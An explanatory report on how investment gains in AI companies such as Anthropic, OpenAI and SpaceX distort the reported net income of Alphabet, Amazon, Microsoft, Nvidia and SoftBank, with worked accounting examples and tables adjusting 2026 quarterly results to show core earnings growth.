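# Core operating earnings and investment gains: how to judge from company accounts whether an AI boom is real

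## How a technology company's profit is reported

A company's profit is its income over a period, usually a quarter or a year, minus its costs. Companies with publicly traded shares publish this calculation in an income statement. In 2025 and 2026, the large US technology companies Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia earned money by selling advertising, software, computing and chips. Their reported profits also included changes in the value of their stakes in other companies, among them the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

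Investors read these statements closely for evidence about AI, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) described the quarterly results as the market's main guide to whether spending on AI is paying off. Net income, the final figure, can be a poor guide. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's sales grew and its operating income rose 30%, but its net income fell 24%, largely because a gain on shares a year earlier had given way to a loss (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Amazon's sales also grew that quarter, and the company announced its highest operating margin ever (Amazon, 2026). Its net income fell 2.4% from the year-earlier quarter, which had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026).

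### From revenue to earnings per share

The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), published by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares the income statement to a flight of stairs. Revenue, the money from selling products and services, is at the top. The first steps down subtract operating costs: production, research, marketing, administration, and depreciation, which is the yearly share of the cost of long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. This leaves operating income. The next step adds or subtracts other income, which includes interest and the gains and losses on investments. Subtracting tax then gives net income, at the bottom. Dividing net income by the number of shares gives earnings per share. Diluted earnings per share also counts the shares that would exist if holders of convertible securities exchanged them for stock.

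Suppose a company has 10 billion shares, a tax rate of 20%, and a stake in a start-up. In the second year, other investors buy shares in the start-up at a much higher price, which raises the value of the company's stake from $10 billion to $40 billion.

| $ billion, except per share | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Operating costs | 70 | 80 | 84 |
| Operating income | 30 | 30 | 36 |
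| Other income | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Income before tax | 30 | 60 | 36 |
| Tax | 6 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Net income | 24 | 48 | 28.8 |
| Earnings per share | $2.40 | $4.80 | $2.88 |

In Year 2 net income doubles, although the business earns the same as it did the year before. In Year 3 operating income rises 20% to its highest level, but net income falls 40% because the stake's value doesn't change. A reader who saw only the bottom two lines would think the business had improved in Year 2 and declined in Year 3.

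The sample statement in the SEC's *What is an income statement?*, a sheet for small businesses, has only interest and tax between an operating profit of $375,000 and net income of $291,000. Many small firms have nothing else to report there. For larger firms, the SEC's *Statements of comprehensive income* (2020), the rule that lists the lines of a US income statement, puts profits on securities under non-operating income and requires companies to state the amount separately, either in the statement or in a note. Readers can therefore usually find an investment gain, even when the statement shows a single line called "other income". The rule also provides a line, normally below tax, for the equity method, under which an investor with significant influence over another company records its share of that company's profits and losses.

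The same list has no line for operating income. *Financial KPIs for Business Entities*, a consultation paper from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, says that those rules require revenue, net income and earnings per share, and that companies may add certain other subtotals. Companies can therefore calculate operating income differently. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards apply in many other countries, found that more than 60 of 100 companies it examined reported an operating profit, calculated in at least nine ways. IASB (2024) therefore issued a new standard, IFRS 18, which fixes a definition from 2027, but it does not bind American companies that report under US rules. A fixed definition also does not make operating income a measure of steady earnings, because the new operating category includes items that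 managers may regard as volatile or non-recurring, as Grant Thornton's *Get ready for IFRS 18* points out.

### Four questions about an item of profit

"One-off" is the usual word for an item that distorts a quarter's profit, but it does not distinguish between four questions: whether the item comes from selling something, including the costs of doing so; whether it is likely to recur; whether the company has realised it by a sale; and whether cash has arrived. The CFA Institute's standard training for financial analysts separates the first two, listing non-operating and non-recurring items as distinct categories.

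| Item | From the business of selling? | Likely to recur? | Realised by a sale? | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee for cloud computing | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | Arrives |
| Depreciation of chips | Yes, as a cost | Yes | Does not apply | Left when the company bought the chips |
| Regulator's fine | Yes, as a cost | Usually not | Does not apply | Leaves on payment |
| Interest on bank deposits | No | Yes | Does not apply | Arrives |
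| Stake revalued every quarter | No | Yes, in unpredictable amounts | No | None |
| Stake sold for cash | No | Not for that stake | Yes | Arrives |
| Stake exchanged for the buyer's shares | No | Not for that stake | Yes | None |

Fines and changes in the value of stakes in other companies are both often labelled "one-off", but they affect the accounts differently. A fine lowers operating income once and is paid in cash. Revaluing a stake doesn't change operating income or bring in cash, but it happens every quarter for as long as the company holds the stake. The amount varies, and a gain can be followed by a loss. Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX, Anthropic and others produced a gain of $99.03 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $8.66 billion in the third, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Such an entry is "recurring" only in the sense that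 some gain or loss will appear, and it can't be used to forecast next year's profit.

Profit and cash can also arrive years apart. If a company has already recorded the rise in a stake's value each quarter, selling the stake brings in a lot of cash but little new profit. In the invented company above, the $30 billion gain in Year 2 brought in no cash. If the company sold the stake for $40 billion in Year 4, it would receive the cash then but record no further gain before tax.

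### GAAP and non-GAAP figures

Figures that follow US accounting rules are called GAAP figures, short for generally accepted accounting principles. To calculate a non-GAAP figure, a company starts from a GAAP figure and adds or removes items by its own definition. Core operating earnings is a non-GAAP figure that equals operating income excluding items unlikely to recur, such as fines and severance charges.

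Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release, for the quarter that ended in September 2026, shows how much the choice of profit measure can affect reported growth. Net income was $36.6 billion under GAAP and $36.4 billion excluding the effect of Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, but the first figure had grown 32% in a year and the second 18%. The growth rates differed because those investments had reduced net income by $3.1 billion a year earlier. Excluding them made Microsoft's 2025 profit look better and its 2026 growth look worse, so we can't assume that companies adjust profit only to flatter themselves.

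Companies have the opportunity to present misleading non-GAAP figures, and the SEC polices this. The SEC staff's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) requires a company that reports such a figure to give the nearest GAAP figure at least equal prominence and to show how it got from one to the other. A measure can mislead if the company strips out unusual charges but keeps unusual gains, or if it removes an item this year but left a similar one in last year. The staff consider some measures misleading however fully the company explains them.

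The guidance also bars a company from describing a charge or gain as "non-recurring" if a similar one occurred within the past two years or is reasonably likely to occur within the next two. Alphabet could not describe its investment gains that way, since it had large ones in 2025 and again in 2026. It could still exclude them from an adjusted figure, because the restriction applies only to the description. Excluding severance is harder to justify, because SEC staff regard an operating expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals. A company that dismisses staff every second or third year and removes the cost each time reports core earnings that are higher than what it earns over those years.

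Comparing companies is even harder. The FASB's staff looked at companies that report EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), the most common measure of this kind, and found that the companies disagreed even on what counts as earnings, interest, depreciation or amortization, according to IAS Plus, a news site of the accounting firm Deloitte. Free cash flow, normally cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets, has no uniform definition either. IFRS 18 will bring some company-defined measures under audit from 2027, but only for companies that use the international standards.

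### What would make an AI boom real

In this report, an AI boom is real if outside customers spend enough of their own money on AI to cover the full cost of supplying it, including hardware.

Outside customers are the households, firms and public bodies that use AI but do not build or supply it. When an AI developer rents computing from a cloud company, the cloud company has made a real sale. For the boom as a whole, though, that payment is a transfer between two suppliers, and it counts only to the extent that the developer's own customers ultimately fund it. Money that a supplier has lent to or invested in its customer does not count. Money from unrelated investors is a harder case because no supplier provided it, but it does not count either, since it is not payment for using AI and it stops when investors lose interest.

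The condition about cost matters because it is easy to find eager buyers for something sold below cost. Chittum concluded from the October 2026 results that demand for AI was hot and spending on it "monstrous", and both can be true even if revenue from AI doesn't cover the spending. Amazon alone expected capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026. Suppliers have to build data centres before anyone can pay to use them, so a boom may fail the test in one year and pass it a few years later. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it will eventually pass.

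Whether AI companies' shares cost too much is a separate question from whether the boom is real. Share prices depend on what buyers expect, so they can be too high even in a real boom, or too low in a false one. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on the day after it reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled, because total revenue and earnings had missed analysts' forecasts. Investment gains can also distort the price-earnings ratio, a common measure of how expensive shares are, which divides the share price by earnings per share. If the invented company's shares cost $72 throughout, investment gains cut the ratio from 30 in Year 1 to 15 in Year 2, making the shares look half as expensive even though core operating earnings have not risen.

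### Who sells to whom, and who owns whom

Nvidia designs most AI chips and sells them to companies that run data centres. The largest buyers are the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which rent out computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Google Cloud. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rent that computing and sell access to their models. Some of those sales go through the cloud companies' marketplaces, which accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

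Ownership follows much the same pattern. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, EconoTimes reported, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives those percentages as the companies' projected stakes in Anthropic after its planned share offering. Alphabet also holds a stake in SpaceX, the rocket company. Microsoft initially provided OpenAI with computing in exchange for a share of profits, according to Siegler (2026) in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*. Nvidia has an investment portfolio of more than $100 billion. It includes a tenth of CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out, according to Uberti, Mollica and Galkina (2026) in the Wall Street Journal article *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy*.

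These cases are part of a wider pattern. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, counted investments by AI firms in other AI firms from 2021 to 2025. Deals in which the two sides also traded with each other made up 16.1% of the total by number and 46.4% by value, so they were larger than average. The economist Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, argued that much of the money Anthropic spends on computing from Amazon and Alphabet comes, directly or indirectly, from Amazon and Alphabet. This claim depends heavily on the word "indirectly", which covers money from other investors whom the two companies' backing reassured. Baker also sees nothing wrong in investing in a promising customer.

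None of the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic gives them control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share offering, describes a class of shares that generally carry no votes and are held mainly by "strategic business partners". A parent company adds the revenue of a subsidiary it controls to its own, but Amazon does not do this with Anthropic. Instead, Anthropic affects Amazon's income statement in two places. Its payments for computing count towards Amazon's revenue, and therefore its operating income, while changes in the value of Amazon's stake count towards other income. An analyst who removes the investment gain excludes only the second effect, and Amazon's operating income still depends in part on Anthropic being able to pay its bills.

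## How a rise in the value of a stake becomes profit

A stake in another company can gain value for years before its holder sells it, and accounting rules determine when the gain enters the holder's profit, depending on the type of stake. Under US rules, a company that owns listed shares records each quarter's change in their price as profit or loss. A company that owns private shares usually waits to record a change in their value until somebody trades them at a new price. A company that owns convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, keeps gains out of net income until the exchange. An investor that uses the equity method generally ignores the share price.

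Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have between them used all of these methods for their stakes in SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the same funding round can raise one holder's profit by billions of dollars without changing another's.

### Listed shares

A company that holds listed shares values them at the market price on the last day of the quarter. It records any change in their value since the previous quarter in other income, even if it sold none of them.

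SpaceX had listed its shares by the end of June 2026. In its filing for the quarter ending that month, Alphabet (2026) disclosed $94.1 billion of SpaceX shares that it could not yet sell, $14.1 billion of them under restrictions that last through the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet valued them all at the quoted price, so its profit included gains based on a price at which it could not yet sell.

Alphabet's chief financial officer attributed the following quarter's loss on shares to SpaceX, according to *Alphabet's SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026). The article wrongly describes SpaceX as unlisted. The error matters because, if SpaceX had still been private, a fall in its value might not have reached Alphabet's accounts for months.

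### Private shares and the measurement alternative

Private shares have no daily price. US rules let a holder estimate their fair value every quarter or use a simpler method called the measurement alternative, which EY's *A closer look at the new guidance* (2018) describes. Under this method, the holder carries the shares at cost and changes the figure in only two cases. The first is an impairment, a write-down the holder makes when it judges that the stake has lost value. The second is an observable price, which means that somebody has bought or sold the same company's shares, or similar ones, in an orderly transaction, usually a new funding round. The holder then revalues its whole stake at the new price and records the difference in net income.

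At the end of June 2026, Alphabet carried $124.3 billion of private shares in this way, for which it had paid $47.6 billion. It had revalued $87.9 billion of them during the quarter. Alphabet's gain on shares for the quarter was $99.0 billion, of which only $278 million came from shares it had sold.

Because the carrying value doesn't change between transactions, shareholders record gains in jumps. If a private company doubles in value steadily over two years and raises money only at the end, its shareholders record two years of gains in a single quarter.

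Once a company lists, the holder values its stake at the quoted price instead of by this method. By then the holder may already have recorded most of its gain. Alphabet's past upward adjustments on private shares totalled $44.5 billion at the end of 2025. It recorded another $114.2 billion in the first half of 2026, but the total in June was only $85.7 billion, so about $73 billion of adjustments had left the private category, probably almost all of them on SpaceX. Alphabet's gains on listed and other shares in the same six months were much smaller, at $21.5 billion.

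### Convertible notes

Amazon first invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, spending $8.0 billion on them between 2023 and 2025. Notes are debt, so the rules for shares do not apply to them. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) says it estimates the notes' fair value and records any gain in accumulated other comprehensive income. This is part of shareholders' equity on the balance sheet, and gains recorded there are not included in net income. When Amazon converts notes into Anthropic's preferred shares, it moves their gain into other income.

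In that quarter Amazon converted some of the notes and recorded a gain of $4.5 billion. Judging from the balances before and after, the converted notes had cost about $0.4 billion, and most of the gain had built up in earlier quarters. Amazon also recorded a gain of $12.3 billion on its preferred shares after a new price for them became available.

By the same arithmetic, the notes that Amazon did not convert rose by only about $1.3 billion over the quarter, although Amazon had valued all its notes at $45.8 billion in December, three times as much as its preferred shares. The most likely reason is that Amazon considers expected share offerings when it estimates the notes' value, so the December figure already included much of the increase. Amazon recorded the increase in the preferred shares only when the transaction took place. Both securities were claims on the same company, and the accounting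 method seems to explain most of the difference.

At the end of March 2026, $36.3 billion of gains on the remaining notes were still outside net income. Converting the notes would add these gains to profit, even in a quarter when Anthropic's value had not changed.

### The equity method and dilution gains

US rules presume that an investor with about 20% or more of the votes has significant influence and must therefore use the equity method. An investor with a smaller stake can also have significant influence, for example through a seat on the board. Under this method, the investor records the stake at what it paid, then adds its share of the investee's profits and subtracts its share of the losses. The stake's market value does not affect this figure unless it falls so far, and for so long, that the investor has to write the stake down.

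Microsoft accounts for OpenAI in this way. By September 2025 it had paid in $11.6 billion of a promised $13 billion and was recording OpenAI's losses in its other income. These losses were hard to see at first. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2025 listed a $4.7 billion expense as "other, net", mostly from equity-method losses, without connecting it to OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*.

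For the next quarter, Microsoft did disclose the effect, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025) relays an estimate that OpenAI itself lost $11.5 billion, which matches $3.1 billion divided by a 27% stake. That calculation is rough because the $3.1 billion is after Microsoft's tax, and 27% is the size of the stake after OpenAI reorganised its ownership in October 2025, not during the quarter.

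OpenAI's reorganisation, known as the recapitalisation, turned Microsoft's losses on OpenAI into a gain. When a company issues shares to new investors, an existing investor owns a smaller percentage of a company that now has more assets. If the new investors pay more per share than the value of the existing investor's shares in its own books, its smaller stake is recorded at a higher value than the larger one was. Accountants treat this as though the investor had sold part of its stake, and they call the profit a dilution gain.

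Microsoft reported that OpenAI added $7.6 billion, or $1.02 a share, to its net income in October to December 2025. According to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft had net gains of $5.9 billion on OpenAI over the nine months to March 2026, mainly because of the dilution gain, compared with net losses of $2.7 billion a year earlier. The losses became gains because OpenAI's ownership had changed, although OpenAI was still unprofitable.

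### One stake under three methods

Suppose an AI company has 100 million shares and an investor pays $1 billion for 10 million of them, a 10% stake. In Year 1 the company loses $2 billion, and after that it breaks even. In Year 2 it sells 25 million new shares to other investors at $300 each, three times what the first investor paid. In Year 3 it lists its existing shares, which begin trading at $300. In Year 4 the price falls 30%, to $210. The tax rate is 20%.

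The table shows the entries in the investor's income statement under three methods. In the first, the investor owns ordinary private shares and uses the measurement alternative until the company it invested in lists. In the second, it holds a note whose value follows the shares and converts it at the listing. In the third, it has a board seat and uses the equity method throughout. Each cell gives the gain or loss before tax, the tax, and the effect on net income, in that order.

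| $ billion | Value of stake | Private shares, then listed | Convertible note | Equity method | Cash received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: company loses $2 billion | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20; −0.04; −0.16 | 0 |
| Year 2: new round at triple the price | 3.0 | +2.00; 0.40; +1.60 | 0 | +0.44; 0.09; +0.35 | 0 |
| Year 3: listing | 3.0 | 0 | +2.00; 0.40; +1.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 4: price falls 30% | 2.1 | −0.90; −0.18; −0.72 | −0.90; −0.18; −0.72 | 0 | 0 |
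| Four years together | | +1.10; 0.22; +0.88 | +1.10; 0.22; +0.88 | +0.24; 0.05; +0.19 | 0 |

The noteholder's gain does exist in Year 2, but it goes into other comprehensive income and reaches net income only on conversion.

Under the equity method, the investor carries its 10% stake at $0.8 billion after the first year's loss. The new round in Year 2 reduces the stake to 8%, so the investor has in effect given up a fifth of its holding, which it carried at $0.16 billion. In return it owns 8% of the $7.5 billion that the newcomers paid into the company, or $0.6 billion. The difference, $0.44 billion, is the dilution gain, and it raises the carrying value to $1.24 billion. The fall in Year 4 requires no entry because even at $210 a share the stake is worth $2.1 billion, more than its carrying value.

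Suppose the investor now sells at $210. It receives $2.1 billion in cash and, under the first two methods, records no further profit. Under the equity method it records a profit of $0.86 billion before tax, which brings its total to $1.1 billion as well. All three methods produce the same profit over the life of the investment and differ only in when they record it.

The tax in the table is deferred tax. A company generally owes tax on a gain when it sells the stake, but it records the expense in the same quarter as the gain and carries the unpaid amount as a liability. Alphabet's gain of $99.0 billion increased its tax expense by $21.9 billion and its net income by $77.1 billion, according to the filing that Hudson Labs (2026) quotes. A loss reduces tax expense in the same way, so Alphabet's loss of $8.66 billion on shares in the third quarter reduced net income by only $6.7 billion, according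 to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Microsoft (2026) also recorded deferred tax on its dilution gain. An analyst who subtracts the whole pre-tax gain from net income therefore removes too much, by almost $22 billion in Alphabet's case.

Two holders of stakes in the same company can even report opposite results. In July to September 2025, while OpenAI's losses were reducing Microsoft's net income, the Japanese investment group SoftBank recorded a gain of 2.16 trillion yen, about $14 billion, on its own stake in OpenAI, Reuters reported. Both companies applied their rules correctly. Microsoft's accounts reflected OpenAI's losses, while SoftBank's reflected the higher price investors were paying for OpenAI shares. Microsoft's figure is a better guide to how OpenAI's business was doing, although it covers only a share of the losses.

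### The 2018 rule change and Warren Buffett's objection

Unrealised gains on shares have been part of US net income only since 2018. Before that, companies classed many of their listed shares as "available for sale" and recorded changes in their value in other comprehensive income until they sold them. Private shares generally stayed at cost unless they lost value. The FASB changed both treatments in January 2016 with ASU 2016-01, which requires holders to include changes in the fair value of shares in net income. The main exceptions are equity-method stakes and companies that the holder controls, as listed in IAS Plus' *FASB issues final standard on classification and measurement of financial instruments* (2016). For listed companies, the standard took effect with financial years beginning after 15 December 2017, according to KPMG's *FASB changes accounting for equity investments and financial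 liabilities* (2016).

The change in the rules for private shares has mattered most for AI. Under the old rules, a company that held Anthropic's preferred shares would usually have recorded nothing in its accounts when Anthropic completed a funding round. It would have recorded the gain when it sold the shares, perhaps many years later.

The best-known critic of the standard is the investor Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned about $170 billion of listed shares at the time. In his 2017 letter to shareholders, quoted in New Constructs' *How ASU 2016-01 Impacts Invested Capital and OCI*, Buffett complained that Berkshire would have to include unrealised gains and losses in every net income figure it reported. The value of the shares it owned could easily move by $10 billion in a quarter. Buffett expected swings of this size to obscure the results of the businesses Berkshire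 ran, making net income useless for analysing the company.

CPA Academy's *Examining Recognition & Measurement of Financial Assets/Liabilities* explains that the FASB adopted the rule because investors make better decisions if net income includes a company's exposure to its investments. A company that owns $170 billion of shares becomes richer or poorer when their prices move, and few readers look at other comprehensive income. The international standard IFRS 9 is more lenient and lets a company choose, when it buys certain shares, to keep their later gains and losses out of profit. The company can't reverse that choice.

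The old treatment also distorted profit. A company about to miss its profit target could sell shares that had risen, keep those that had fallen, and report only the gains. The 2018 rule mostly ended this practice because a company now records gains and losses whether or not it sells. In the same letter, Buffett said realised gains were as random as unrealised ones.

Buffett was right that net income no longer measures how a company's business is doing, and the FASB was right that the gains exist even if the accounts don't show them. Readers can accept both points if they look at the rest of the income statement as well as net income. But the FASB's argument is weaker for private shares. If the purpose is to inform investors about a company's exposure, leaving a stake at an old price until the next funding round informs them late and in sudden steps.

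### How reliable the prices are

A funding round sets a price for every share, even if only a few are sold. In the example above, newcomers paid in $7.5 billion and the value of the 100 million existing shares rose by $20 billion. If the company had sold just one million new shares at $300, raising $0.3 billion, an investor using the measurement alternative would still have recorded a $2 billion gain, because the rule requires an orderly transaction but sets no minimum size.

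A buyer may also be willing to pay more for shares if it gains business from the company that issues them. In the quarter when Amazon invested $15.0 billion in OpenAI, the two companies announced that OpenAI would expand its commitment to AWS by $100 billion over eight years. The accounting analyst Robert Willens told Fortune (2026) that the cloud companies can influence the value of an asset they own by doing business with the company that issued it. This matters less if unrelated investors that have no contracts with the company supply most of the money in a round. The price is then hard to attribute to the company's suppliers, though it could still be too high.

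Some shares carry special rights, so the price of one class does not automatically apply to another. New investors in private companies often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose the newcomers in the example had this right and the company was later sold for $7.5 billion. They would take the entire sum, and the first investor's ordinary shares, which it had carried at $300 each, would be worth nothing. Holders are supposed to adjust for such differences. Alphabet starts from the observed price and adjusts it using option pricing models and other methods, whose inputs include the rights attached to each security, the expected volatility of its price and the time until the holder can sell.

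Accountants sort fair values into three levels by the evidence behind them. Level 1 values are quoted prices for identical assets in active markets. Level 2 values come from other observable evidence, such as prices of similar assets or trades in an inactive market. Level 3 values depend on inputs that nobody outside the company can observe, and Amazon warns that they "require significant judgment". Its Anthropic notes, worth an estimated $42.2 billion in March 2026, are at Level 3. The estimate depends partly on when Amazon expects Anthropic to go public and how much it discounts the notes for being hard to sell.

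The levels describe the evidence for a value and are a poor guide to how wrong the value may be. Amazon also puts price adjustments to its preferred shares in Anthropic and OpenAI at Level 3, whereas Alphabet classed most of the private shares it revalued in the second quarter as Level 2, although both companies start from observed transactions. Level 1 is the most reliable category, but even a Level 1 value is a good record of the price only on the day it was measured. Alphabet's SpaceX shares were at Level 1 and produced the loss in the following quarter.

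Losses on private shares tend to appear in the accounts later than gains. A company that is doing well raises money often, and each round gives its shareholders a higher price to record. A company in trouble avoids selling shares at a lower price for as long as it can, so its shareholders have no new transaction to record and must decide whether to write the stake down. By June 2026 Alphabet had made $85.7 billion of upward adjustments to the private shares it still held and $9.1 billion of downward ones. Most of this difference presumably reflects real gains, since the value of AI companies had risen enormously. But if their value began to fall, the accounts of companies that use the measurement alternative would probably be among the last places where the fall appeared.

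### SoftBank, where investment gains are most of the profit

Alphabet and Amazon make investment gains on top of the profits of a large business, whereas at SoftBank the investment gains are the larger part. SoftBank owns a Japanese telephone company and other businesses, but describes itself as an investment holding company. In the year to March 2026 it reported a net profit of 5.0 trillion yen (about $31 billion), the largest in Japanese history.

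SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain on investments at 7.29 trillion yen, more than its income before tax of 6.13 trillion. According to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group’s FY 2025 Net Profit Hits Japan Record* (2026), 6.73 trillion of the gain came from OpenAI alone. Gross profit and selling and administrative expenses were both 4.02 trillion yen, so the businesses and the head office together almost exactly broke even before interest. Without the gain on investments, SoftBank would have reported a pre-tax loss of 1.15 trillion yen. That somewhat overstates the loss, because SoftBank also deducted 0.53 trillion for outside investors' share of its funds' results. Excluding both the gain and this deduction gives a loss of about 0.62 trillion.

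SoftBank reports under international accounting rules, which have no measurement alternative. It estimates the fair value of its funds' private holdings every quarter and includes the changes in profit, even if no transaction has taken place. A rise or fall in OpenAI's value can therefore reach SoftBank's accounts earlier than those of an American holder, but SoftBank's figures rely more on estimates.

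SoftBank also lists the gains in a different place, directly below gross profit, and has no line for operating income. Without that line, which excludes investment gains in Alphabet's accounts, a reader has to do the subtraction described above. IFRS 18 will probably not help much, because it lets companies whose main business is investing include investment results in operating profit.

Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026) reports that SoftBank made a net loss of 1.1 trillion yen ($7 billion) in July to September 2026. It had made a profit of 2.5 trillion yen in the same quarter of 2025. In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* (2026), the chief financial officer says accounting profit alone gives an incomplete picture and prefers net asset value, the value of the company's holdings minus its net debt. This is a sensible measure for an investment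 company, but it depends on the same estimates of OpenAI's value as accounting profit does.

Investment gains bring in no cash, but they can help a company borrow. By March 2026 SoftBank's stake in OpenAI had cost $34.6 billion and was worth an estimated $79.6 billion, according to Quartz (2026). SoftBank limits its net debt to 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and 35% in an emergency. When OpenAI's estimated value rises, so does the value of SoftBank's holdings, and it can borrow more within these limits. It arranged a $40 billion loan facility in March 2026 and had drawn half of it by July to buy more of OpenAI.

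The ratio in March was 17.0%, and net asset value was 40.1 trillion yen. These figures imply holdings of about 48.3 trillion yen and net debt of about 8.2 trillion. If the holdings had lost 30% of their value, as the shares in the example did, the ratio would have risen to about 24%, just below the normal limit, even with no new borrowing by SoftBank.

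## Taking investment gains out of four companies' results

To see how a company's business performed, a reader can remove investment gains from its profit in four steps:

1. Take the company's net income for the quarter.
2. Subtract the investment gain after tax, or add back the loss.
3. Do the same for the quarter a year earlier, and work out the growth between the two results.
4. Look for unusual charges, such as fines, in the operating income of both quarters, and work out its growth without them.

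If the company gives only the gain before tax, step 2 uses this formula:

Net income without the gain = net income − gain before tax × (1 − tax rate on the gain)

The second step is easy for Alphabet because it publishes the gain's after-tax effect. Its $99 billion gain in the second quarter of 2026 added $77.1 billion to net income. Without that, net income falls from $112.1 billion to $35.0 billion. The gain also accounted for $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*), leaving $2.85 without it.

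Amazon reports its investment gains only before tax, so a reader has to estimate the tax rate. Its results for the second quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026) list $42.0 billion of gains on debt securities in other comprehensive income, after $13.7 billion of tax. Most of these gains must come from its Anthropic notes. The tax is about 25% of the pre-tax gains, while Alphabet's figures imply a rate of about 22%.

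This difference matters when the gain is larger than the rest of the profit. Assuming a 25% tax rate, Amazon's net income without gains grew 30% in that quarter, compared with 21% at a 22% rate. Operating income avoids the problem because companies calculate it before tax.

A reader should also subtract only the investment gain, not all of other income, which includes interest. Alphabet (2025) described its other income for the third quarter of 2025 as "a net gain of $12.8 billion". Xinhua reported a year later that only $10.7 billion of that came from shares.

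### Nine quarters with and without the gains

The table below applies the first three steps to recent quarters. Nvidia's quarters end late in the month shown, and ≈ marks an estimate.

| Quarter to | Net income, $ billion | Gain or loss after tax | Net income without it | Year earlier, without gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | 112.1 | 77.1 | 35.0 | 28.2 (as reported) |
| Alphabet, September 2026 | 26.5 | −6.7 | 33.2 | ≈26.6 |
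| Amazon, March 2026 | 30.3 | ≈12.6 | ≈17.7 | ≈14.7 |
| Amazon, June 2026 | 62.6 | ≈40.0 | ≈22.6 | ≈17.3 |
| Amazon, September 2026 | 20.7 | None named | 20.7 | ≈14.1 |
| Microsoft, September 2026 | 36.6 | 0.2 | 36.4 | 30.8 |
| Nvidia, April 2026 | 58.3 | 12.8 | 45.5 | 19.1 |
| Nvidia, July 2026 | 59.7 | 5.7 | 54.0 | 24.8 |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | 65.3 | ≈0.5 | ≈64.8 | 31.9 (as reported) |

For Amazon's March quarter, the calculation removes gains of $16.8 billion before tax in 2026 and about $3.3 billion in 2025. For the June quarter, it removes "other income (expense), net", which excludes interest. This was $53.4 billion in 2026, which Amazon attributes primarily to Anthropic, and $1.1 billion in 2025. Amazon named no gain for the September 2026 quarter, and the table assumes there was none.

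Microsoft and Nvidia publish their own adjusted figures. Nvidia's also exclude some acquisition costs, but these are only about $0.2 billion a quarter. Two of the year-earlier figures are unadjusted. If they included investment gains, the growth rates for those quarters in the next table are too low.

| Quarter to | Growth in net income | Growth without gains | Operating income, $ billion | Growth in operating income |
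|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | 298% | 24% | ≈40.7 | 30% |
| Alphabet, September 2026 | −24% | 25% | 40.6 | 30% |
| Amazon, March 2026 | 77% | 20% | 23.9 | 30% |
| Amazon, June 2026 | 245% | 30% | 27.5 | 43% |
| Amazon, September 2026 | −2% | 47% | 28.1 | 61% |
| Microsoft, September 2026 | 32% | 18% | 45.9 | 21% |
| Nvidia, April 2026 | 211% | 139% | 53.5 | 147% |
| Nvidia, July 2026 | 126% | 118% | 63.7 | 124% |
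| Nvidia, October 2026 | 105% | 103% | 77.5 | 115% |

Excluding investment gains, profit grew by at least 18% in each of these quarters. The gains greatly exaggerated this growth in some quarters and hid it in others. Alphabet is the clearest case, as its reported growth went from 298% to −24% in three months while its growth without gains barely changed.

Net income without investment gains grew more slowly than operating income in all nine quarters. Part of the reason is interest, which operating income leaves out. In the second quarter of 2025 Amazon earned $0.6 billion more in interest than it paid, and a year later it paid slightly more than it earned. Its long-term debt almost doubled in the first half of 2026. Amazon's tax rate on its profit excluding investment gains also seems to have risen. A company that borrows to build data centres can therefore report rapid growth in operating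 income while its shareholders' profit grows more slowly.

Alphabet's net income fell in the third quarter of 2026 because other income went from a gain of $12.8 billion to a loss of $8.2 billion, as EconoTimes reported. dpa-AFX's *Alphabet Q3 Profit Falls Despite 25% Revenue Growth; Cloud Revenue Doubles* (2026) wrongly attributed the fall to higher expenses. Operating costs rose by 22%, but revenue rose by 25%, so operating income was higher than a year before.

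### Gains and losses in the comparison quarter

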